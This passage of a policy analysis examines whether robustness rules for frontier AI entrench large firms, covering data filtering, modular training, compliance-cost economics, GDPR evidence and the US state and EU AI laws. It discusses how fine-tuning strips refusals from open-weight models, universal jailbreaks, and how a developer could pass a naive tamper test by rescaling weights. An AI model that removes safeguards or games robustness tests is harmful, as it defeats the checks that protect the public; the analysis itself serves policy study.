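Without rescaling, the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by about 10 percentage points on the training questions. Rescaling it closed that gap. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own, though they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. They also prove more generally that removing information about the correct answers doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. They do so by constructing an artificial model that contains no such information yet learns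 the answers in a single step.

This seriously weakens one use of the *Deep Ignorance* results, because a slower start in a short fine-tuning run isn't reliable evidence that missing knowledge is holding the attacker back. But it doesn't show that filtering is useless. The rescaled model still trailed, 54.0% to 60.0%, on new questions, which better test whether it had learned the subject or only memorised answers. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the gap might be real or might be chance.

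The comparison also favours the critics in one respect, because the researchers rescaled the filtered model to learn faster but left the unfiltered model in its original form. An attacker could rescale the unfiltered model too, and if it also learned faster, some of filtering's advantage would return. The experiment was also far shorter than the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, and answering multiple-choice questions is far short of building a working weapon. An attacker with a filtered model still has to find suitable dangerous material to train it on, while someone who only wants to remove refusals doesn't.

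The slowed-down model in the last row of the table learned more slowly than the filtered model, although it had seen all the dangerous material. So if a law required models to withstand a certain number of fine-tuning steps, a developer could pass a naive test by making a free adjustment that adds no protection. For the test to be useful, skilled testers would have to search for the fastest attack on each model, which would add to the fixed cost of compliance.

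### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part

Filtering also fails if dangerous documents slip past the filter. Modular training, which Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio worked on in 2026, is meant to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a dedicated set of weights that the developer can later remove. In an earlier version, from December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology this way. Relearning biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a common unlearning method.

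Seven times as many fine-tuning steps can still be few if the starting number is very small. The critique by Rosati and colleagues also applies here, because the number of steps depends on how the remaining weights are scaled. The commercial appeal is clearer, since a developer could train one model, publish it without the dangerous part, and offer the complete version to approved researchers through its own service. Filtering would require it to train two models. Modular training could therefore make safer publication cheaper, but only for a developer that also hosts its model.

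### What a larger budget buys

Filtering takes little compute even for a well-protected open-weight model. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for about 22 days, or roughly 3.2 million chip-hours. Screening a token takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained. If filtering took 1% of the compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it would therefore take about 0.3% for Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. That would be around 9,500 chip-hours, or $38,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Reflection would probably have to screen more text than it finally used, so the true figure could be several times higher and still be small.

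Mistakes are more expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. For Beam, another pretraining run would cost about $13 million at the same price. A frontier developer can afford that more easily and can run more trial versions beforehand. This advantage comes from scale, and closed and open-weight developers of the same size share it equally.

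Cost doesn't seem to be what keeps open-weight developers from filtering dangerous material out of their pretraining data. Reflection had 10,500 chips for a four-week run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Yet it removed only duplicates, adult content and personal information from the pretraining data for its model Beam, and left filters for specific dangers to future models. Beam then answered 52% of the questions correctly on the text-only part of a virology test where human experts scored 21%, level with the third-best of the 12 other open-weight models in the comparison.

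Competition between open-weight models may explain the choice better. Reflection judges a release by whether it adds risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose. By that standard, a filter achieves little while a similar unfiltered model is available, because an attacker will download that one instead. The developer would bear the full expense of filtering and any loss of useful biology knowledge, while the public would gain almost nothing until other developers filtered theirs too. A legal requirement could change that, but only if it covered every developer whose models could serve as substitutes.

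There is also little evidence that larger models keep their safeguards better. When Reflection increased the size of the model in its safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, wrongful refusals fell by almost half, but performance on harmful requests got slightly worse (by 3.1%). The comparison didn't test tampering. Larger models can learn more from each example, so they might need more thorough filtering, but Casper and colleagues say this is unclear.

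So the handicap comes mostly from release itself. Even if a company spends ten times as much on training a model to refuse harmful requests, a short fine-tuning run can remove those refusals once the weights are public. The loss of control is permanent, as UK AISI notes, and more spending can't reverse it. A developer can postpone the loss by serving the model itself before publishing the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3 for about 11 days. It can then fix problems that early users reveal, though such a short period won't reveal many.

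Premise 3 is therefore right about refusals, which open-weight developers of any size can't make last. It is less certain about knowledge that a model never acquired. A law requiring lasting refusals would exclude nearly all open-weight models, however much their developers could spend, but most companies able to pretrain a large model could comply with a law requiring filtered training data.

### Costs that developers could share

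Developers could share much of the cost of filtering. One organisation could build a filtered dataset, check it carefully and let others train on it, which would help small developers most. Several groups have already published the tools they used to assemble open datasets. Publishing the filter or a list of removed documents might help an attacker find dangerous material, so it would be safer to share only the cleaned data. O'Brien and colleagues also released their filtered models, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to test them.

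Firms that adapt someone else's weights would pay nothing extra for training-data filtering, because the model still lacks the filtered knowledge unless somebody adds it back. They do have to check again after each fine-tune that the model refuses harmful requests. Red-teaming for tampering would be harder to share, since each new model needs its own search for the fastest attack, but a public institute could run that search for several developers. None of these measures would stop someone from giving a filtered model dangerous documents, so a host that wanted to prevent this would still need a guard model.

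Closed developers that offer fine-tuning services face part of the same risk. Casper and colleagues note that in several of the studies showing how fine-tuning removes safeguards, researchers carried out their attacks through such services. But a closed developer can stop offering the service if checking customers' fine-tuning jobs proves too expensive, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't stop anyone from fine-tuning them.

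## Why compliance costs can favour large firms

Premise 5, that a robustness requirement falls harder on open-weight developers, relies partly on fixed costs, such as the cost of testing a model against attack. Studies of earlier regulation suggest that it often burdens small firms more than large ones. But the measured gaps are smaller than dividing a fixed cost by each firm's revenue would predict, and medium-sized firms sometimes bear the heaviest burden. Revenue may also be the wrong basis for comparison when a company gives its model away.

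### A fixed bill and an exemption

A fixed cost F takes up a share F/R of a firm's revenue R. Suppose, for illustration, that meeting a robustness rule costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the rule covers everyone and then if it exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
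|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2.0% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption shifts the heaviest burden, relative to size, from the smallest firms to those just above the exemption threshold. These firms have to bear the compliance cost while competing with both exempt firms and very large firms that can easily absorb it.

The exemption also penalises growth. Suppose a firm's profit before compliance costs is 10% of its revenue. With revenue of $499 million, it makes $49.9 million. If its revenue grows to $501 million, it must pay the $10 million compliance cost, and its profit drops to $40.1 million. It would need $599 million in revenue to recover its earlier profit, so it might prefer to turn customers away or split into two companies. A legislature could phase the duties in, but safety tests are hard to do in part.

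Compliance costs are partly fixed and partly grow with the size of the firm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with European privacy law at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones, about 41 times as much. If the large firms had 100 times the revenue, their cost as a share of revenue would be about 2.4 times smaller. If the cost were purely fixed, that share would be 100 times smaller. The cost of a guard model also has a fixed part and a part that grows with the size of the firm.

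### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

A large firm may profit from a rule even if the rule raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain this with a market in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals accept it. Each rival keeps producing until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. If a rule raises the rivals' marginal costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

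In this model, that happens when

ΔA < ΔM / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × r))

Here ΔA is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔM is the increase in its rivals' marginal cost, and m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by d% and rivals expand their output by r%.

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, d is 0.5 and r is 2. The right-hand side is then ΔM divided by 1.625. If the rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit, the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than about 62 cents. That limit would be lower if customers were more willing to stop buying.

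Salop and Scheffman mention product standards as one way for a dominant firm to raise its rivals' costs, since a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin them loses money at first and may never recover it. Under some conditions, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits, provided that newcomers can't easily enter.

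The theory fits robustness costs imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early work dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost can make a small rival leave the market, but gives it no reason to produce less if it stays. The $10 million rule therefore helps the large firm only if it drives a rival out or keeps one from entering. One exit can be enough. Suppose the firm with $50 million in revenue gives up, and the firm with $10 billion picks up half of the smaller firm's business. If the large firm makes 50 cents of gross profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it gains $12.5 million a year, which is more than the rule costs it. It would gain this whether or not it had lobbied for the rule.

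### Evidence from European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful test case because it covers companies of every size and many economists have studied it. It limits what companies may do with personal data and requires them to protect it.

In theory, even the GDPR's fines weigh more on small firms. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). For companies with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €20 million, so a company with revenue of €50 million could be fined 40% of its annual revenue. In practice, most fines up to September 2022 were €10,000 or less, and the seven largest went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

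#### Web technology vendors

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and December 2018, using a browser that appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

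The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%, for all vendors and from 348 to 436, or 25%, for advertising vendors. Both remained far below 2,500, the level at which American regulators called a market highly concentrated. But the index probably understates Google's position, because sites often use several advertising vendors, and Google's platform was on 78% of the sites. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

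By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues had no control group of unaffected websites, so they relied mainly on the change in the first week. Peukert and Bechtold (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it.

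Fixed costs probably explain little of this, because customers made most of the cuts within days of the deadline. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they expected a better product or less legal risk. Similarly, a bank worried about liability might choose the most famous AI developer as a shortcut, no matter how much a smaller one had spent on robustness. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw the risk was low. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

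#### Mobile apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) argue in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that compliance costs affect existing and new apps differently. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and withdraws it if that is too little to justify the cost of compliance, while the developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. A law that is expensive to comply with should therefore remove existing apps that few people use, but it may also prevent new apps that would have become popular.

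Their data cover 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of all apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but these had an average market share of only 3.3%. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, which suggests developers were bad at predicting which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate the missing apps would, in the long run, reduce the benefit consumers get from the app market by about a third.

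Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to support newer versions of its software, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and there was no similar drop in its store.

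The critics seem to be right about the apps that disappeared. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the Play Store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues see this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but the pattern would be the same if Google had removed apps worldwide. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but this could also be because Google was removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

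The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store. The decline there began before the GDPR took effect, so developers may have been anticipating the law, or there may have been some other cause. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of apps, though perhaps by less than the store data suggest.

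#### Studies with a comparison group

Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data relative to the American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law was equivalent to a 22.4% increase in the cost of data, with smaller increases for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. These estimates exclude multinationals and cover only costs that vary with production, so they leave out much of the fixed cost that premise 5 is about.

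A small percentage rise in costs can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit. If a software firm keeps 8 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, and its costs rise by 0.62% while its prices stay the same, it loses about 7% of its profit. This makes it easier to believe the estimate in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) that firms exposed to the GDPR lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

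Johnson's review concludes that research so far mostly finds greater harm to smaller firms. It also describes a British study in which the sectors that privacy regulators watched most closely had 12% less market entry and 13% more exit than other sectors. However, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies between 2015 and 2020 and affected large companies more strongly, although the effect has since faded. Large companies may suffer more when a law restricts the data their business depends on, even if they can easily afford the paperwork.

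### American firms and the burden in the middle

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated what American firms spend complying with all kinds of regulation, not only privacy law. They rated how closely each of 19,636 job tasks relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By their most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

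The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to 500 employees at least partly to rules that exempt small businesses. Above that size, fixed costs seem to matter more, since large firms can hand compliance to specialists. The researchers found no evidence that regulators' enforcement efforts explain the pattern.

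The 18% gap gives a rough idea of how much of the cost is fixed. If all of it were fixed, a firm with 5,000 employees would spend a tenth as large a share of its wages on compliance as a firm with 500. If instead each firm pays a fixed amount plus a constant percentage of its wages, and the fixed amount is negligible for the largest firms, an 18% gap implies that the fixed amount makes up about 15% of compliance spending at a firm with 500 employees.

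This figure could be too low, because the largest firms may have to follow additional rules, which would hide some of their advantage. Trebbi and colleagues also studied only existing firms and didn't separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. Their data therefore leave out firms that never opened because of that cost, and those firms matter most for entrenchment. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that compliance costs in general behave like the $10 million in the example.

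### What can reduce the burden on small firms

Small developers can share some fixed costs. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million covers things every developer needs, such as test questions, labelled examples and screening software, and 20 developers split that part equally. Each then pays $400,000 for the shared work and $2 million for its own. For the firm with $50 million in revenue, the cost falls from 20% of revenue to 4.8%. A public standard could also reduce costs by sparing each firm the work of deciding what the law requires.

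A firm can also buy compliance as a service and pay by usage, which turns part of a fixed cost into a variable one. Suppliers appeared quickly after the GDPR. Johnson reports that there were 368 privacy technology vendors in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017. In AI, a testing company could reuse many of its attacks across clients, since attacks that break a well-defended model often work on others. But outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in American finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite.

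A rule might even help small firms by making buyers trust sellers they have never heard of. Customers who can't tell a robust model from a fragile one have good reason to stay with a well-known developer, but they have less reason to if the law sets a minimum standard and someone checks that models meet it. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, customers can also be better off despite a higher price if the rule makes the product more valuable to them.

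The GDPR doesn't seem to have helped small web vendors reassure their customers, perhaps because it was too vague. Demirer and colleagues note that it requires "appropriate" protective measures without specifying them, so a small vendor had no simple way to prove that it complied. A robustness law with a clear pass mark would give a small developer proof to show its customers. However, the pass mark would have to be hard to cheat, unlike a fine-tuning test that a developer can pass by rescaling the weights.

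### When the product is free

If an open-weight developer earns little or nothing directly from its model, F/R will be very large, but it will be a poor guide to what the developer will do. Two hypothetical companies illustrate this.

The first company earns $10 billion a year from other products and gives its model away. Publishing the weights is worth $5 million a year to it, because outsiders improve the model and the publicity helps with recruitment. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of its revenue, but publishing would now lose it $5 million a year, so it stops publishing. The second company earns $50 million a year by hosting its own open-weight model, and publishing the weights attracts customers who add $15 million to its annual profit. The same compliance cost is 20% of its revenue, but it still gains $5 million a year by publishing, so it keeps publishing.

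Each company weighs the cost against what it gains from publishing. An exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million would help the second company, which would have kept publishing anyway, but it would not keep the first company's model available. Neither company has a financial reason to count the benefits that users get from a free model, or the harm that people do with it.

The app market offers the closest evidence on free products. Only 6% of the apps that Janßen and colleagues studied charged for downloads, and just over two thirds of app revenue came from advertising. Apps that sold things to their users were less likely to disappear around the time of the GDPR than apps that didn't. This fits the idea that free products are fragile, though Janßen and colleagues attribute the difference to the apps with sales relying less on personal data for income.

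A small team can make an app cheaply, whereas a $10 million compliance cost would be only 2% of the cost of an AI model that took $500 million to train. Published weights also stay in circulation whatever their developer decides, unlike an app removed from a store, so compliance costs would mostly affect future releases. If AI developers are as bad at predicting success as Janßen and colleagues found app developers to be, some of the releases that never happen would have been widely used.

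A rule discourages publishing in particular only if compliance costs more for open models than for closed ones. If a developer that has finished training a model must pay $10 million whether it publishes the weights or sells access, the cost gives it no reason to prefer selling access. Only the extra costs of publishing do that, such as testing how easily someone can fine-tune the safeguards away. If those tests cost $3 million, the developer will still publish whenever publishing is worth at least $3 million more to it than keeping the weights private.

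This reasoning doesn't apply to developers that can't realistically sell access. A university group that adapts someone else's open-weight model and publishes the result may have no customers or hosting service, so it would have to pay the full cost out of a grant. An exemption based on revenue would work well for such a group because it has hardly any revenue.

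## Which developers the frontier AI laws reach

Premise 4 is that laws or buyers make robustness a condition of releasing or selling a model. As of December 2026, none of the four main laws on frontier AI sets a minimum level of robustness for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The European Union goes further and requires developers to reduce certain risks, but it doesn't specify by how much. The American laws also exempt most of the small firms that, according to the entrenchment argument, they would hurt.

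### The four laws

The earliest state law is *California SB 53* (2025), cited here from AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat many of its definitions word for word. All three concern catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The table compares them with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

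| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main heavier duties | Safety framework, risk summaries | Same, plus registration and a share of the state's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Adversarial testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity |
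| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
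| Published weights | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Less documentation, unless the model has systemic risk |

A developer that crosses the state laws' compute threshold but has less than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, has far fewer duties. It must publish a short report with each release, covering details such as supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the fines in the table apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and face little paperwork until its revenue passed that threshold.

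The first version of New York's law would have treated that start-up as a large developer. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The switch to a revenue test especially helps open-weight developers, because giving a model away probably brings in less money but doesn't reduce the cost of training it.

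The EU sets no revenue threshold for its duties on general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires developers of these models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines.

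The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Enforcement of the general-purpose model rules began on schedule.

### Promises instead of a pass mark

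The state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it applies "mitigations" to catastrophic risks, but let the developer choose them. One developer might promise not to release a model if testers find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. Another might promise only to consider the test results. Both would comply as long as they described their approach and then followed it.

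A developer's own promises are binding, though, because breaking them can lead to a fine. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also change a framework it finds too demanding, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's law requires somewhat more detail than California's, but it doesn't set a minimum standard either.

A jailbreak also doesn't count as a critical safety incident by itself. The state definitions cover harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If UK AISI had found its universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after launch, the jailbreaks alone wouldn't have required a report.

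The definitions exclude the risk of a model giving out information that is already public, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". An open-weight developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because another downloadable model gives the same answers. Reflection's practice of comparing its releases with similar open-weight models wouldn't be enough to qualify.

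Illinois's audit will make it harder for large developers to break their promises. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an independent auditor must report each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and describe any material departures. The auditor doesn't have to measure how well the model resists attack. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer with a demanding framework may pay for a longer audit than one that promised little.

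EU law comes closer to what premise 4 requires, because developers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk as well as describe it. One way to show that they comply is to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, protections should be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model, but there is no maximum attack success rate. Özcan and colleagues note that, because published weights are hard to monitor, the Code instead emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

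The effect on open-weight developers will depend on whether the Commission requires refusals that survive fine-tuning, which almost none of them could provide, or accepts filtered training data and evidence that the model lacks the most dangerous abilities. The Commission may be slow to set a clear standard, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

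### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

A start-up that downloads a frontier open-weight model and adapts it for banks is not a frontier developer under California or New York law. Both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and the start-up hasn't done so, even if the original developer did. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, but the start-up would still avoid that state's framework and audit requirements, and its fines, because its revenue is below $500 million.

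The EU could treat the start-up as the developer of a new model, but only after a very large amount of fine-tuning. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Reflection's Beam, that would be over a million chip-hours even if only pretraining counted. Below that threshold, the start-up is mainly a customer with some rights under the rules. According to 高, it can complain to the Commission if the original developer's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity is inadequate.

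The start-up's product may matter more than how it trained the model. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists credit scoring, exam scoring and selecting job applicants among the high-risk uses. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. From December 2027, a credit-scoring product will have to meet this requirement whether its model is open or closed. An open-weight model might make compliance easier, because the start-up can run its own probes on it.

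### A large American company that publishes weights

Meta kept its model Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If both models took more than 10^26 operations to train, the state laws would treat them the same. The laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. The laws require Meta's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, so deciding to release them isn't a violation.

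The cost of complying therefore gives Meta little reason to keep version 1.2 closed. Publishing the weights could even lead to fewer incident reports, because the deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, and a developer that publishes weights may never hear about incidents it could have found in its logs if the model were closed. The choice matters more in Europe, where the Code calls for developers to consider how they release a model.

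The state laws also put no duties on a company merely for hosting someone else's model. If a cloud service runs Muse Spark 1.2 without a guard model, these laws don't require it to add one. The laws therefore leave out some of the companies that can still monitor users once the weights are public.

### A Chinese laboratory

The state laws also apply to foreign developers. New York's law covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which presumably includes Kimi K3 whenever someone runs a copy there. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users in those states (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

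Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, would have the heavier duties only if it crossed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a laboratory inside a large technology group could cross the revenue threshold without earning anything from its model. Training on another model's outputs might keep a laboratory below the compute threshold, because the definition counts the computing power used to train and modify the laboratory's own model and doesn't explicitly include the computing power used to train the other model.

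Even if the laws cover a Chinese laboratory, they could be hard to enforce. A New York court could fine a company in Beijing $1 million, but collecting the money could be difficult if the company has no American assets. Failing to register adds $1,000 a day. Neither penalty would remove the weights from American servers, and American companies using the weights wouldn't owe anything. An American open-weight developer of the same size would find the law harder to ignore, so weak enforcement might favour its Chinese rivals.

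The EU has more leverage over companies that sell services in Europe, because it can fine them a share of their worldwide turnover and restrict access to their models. But as under the GDPR, the maximum fine is proportionally heavier for small companies. A laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could be fined €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

### A closed frontier developer

Training one model above the compute line makes a large closed developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic a frontier developer, with every duty in the table. But its framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. Whether the laws cover a particular product therefore depends on how much computing power went into it.

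### Whom a 10^26 line reaches

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed data on Claude's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, and some of these advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The state laws also count reinforcement learning, and Anthropic confirmed that its figure includes it, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

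A reply to the post points out that the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the laws' compute threshold. If they did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, but the state duties don't cover most of the models it released in 2026. If none of its models exceeded the threshold and it had no plans for one that would, Anthropic wouldn't be a frontier developer under these laws, whatever its revenue.

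Open-weight models can be much further below the line. At six operations per parameter for each token, pretraining Beam took about

6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Reinforcement learning used a little over twice as many chip-hours as pretraining. If the chips ran at the same rate in both, the total would be about 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold but roughly equal to the EU's, so Beam could fall outside all three state laws and still count as a systemic-risk model in the EU.

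The laws' coverage could widen or shrink. Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models were above 10^26 operations in 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These projections depend on how much more computing power developers use. Better training methods could shrink coverage by reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028.

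A fixed compute threshold would then cover the first developer to reach a capability but miss rivals that matched it later with less computing power. This is bad for safety if the capability is dangerous, but it also makes the law less of a barrier to entry. Developers some way behind the frontier, including many open-weight developers, are the most likely to benefit.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can estimate their compute in advance because they plan their training runs, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The public learned about the Claude models' compute only when Anthropic chose to disclose it.

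Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. The developer can forecast the loss before training ends, and outsiders could measure it if the developer published the pretrained weights. But it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning. California could also test models directly for dangerous abilities, though a developer would then learn whether the law covered its model only after paying to train it.

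### What compliance might cost

Because of the compute threshold, the state laws are unlikely to cost a developer much compared with training. At Beam's rate of work per chip and an assumed $4 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $390 million. If the developer needed 15 full-time compliance staff at $400,000 each and paid $2 million for the Illinois audit, it would spend $8 million a year, or about 2% of the cost of one such training run. That would be at most 1.6% of revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold, and 0.04% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

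These staffing and audit figures are assumptions. The audit figure is harder to estimate because Illinois's law doesn't specify a price and the first required audits are more than a year away. Early audits could be expensive because few firms have the necessary expertise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement, while Illinois's takes effect in 2028.

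This estimate should exclude the cost of improving the model, since the state laws don't require a particular level of robustness. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results may need only some extra staff and an auditor. One that has never written a safety framework will have more to do, whether or not it publishes its weights.

One framework can probably satisfy all three states' laws, so complying in all three shouldn't cost three times as much as complying in one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the states' programmes, but neither law specifies the basis for those shares. Even if each large developer paid $1 million, that would be at most 0.2% of its revenue.

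The cost of complying in Europe is harder to estimate because reducing a risk could mean anything from writing better documentation to retraining a model. Europe also doesn't exempt developers with little revenue if their models pose systemic risk. At worst, an open-weight developer would pay for adversarial testing, learn that the Commission considered the safeguards too easy to remove, and then have to keep the model out of Europe. The lost sales and users could then matter much more than the cost of the tests.

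### The federal review

The US government also began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026. Little about it is public, but as of August it apparently excluded open-weight models, both Chinese and American, according to MacCarthy. The exclusion followed a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy argues that the review is not really voluntary, because companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or other measures.

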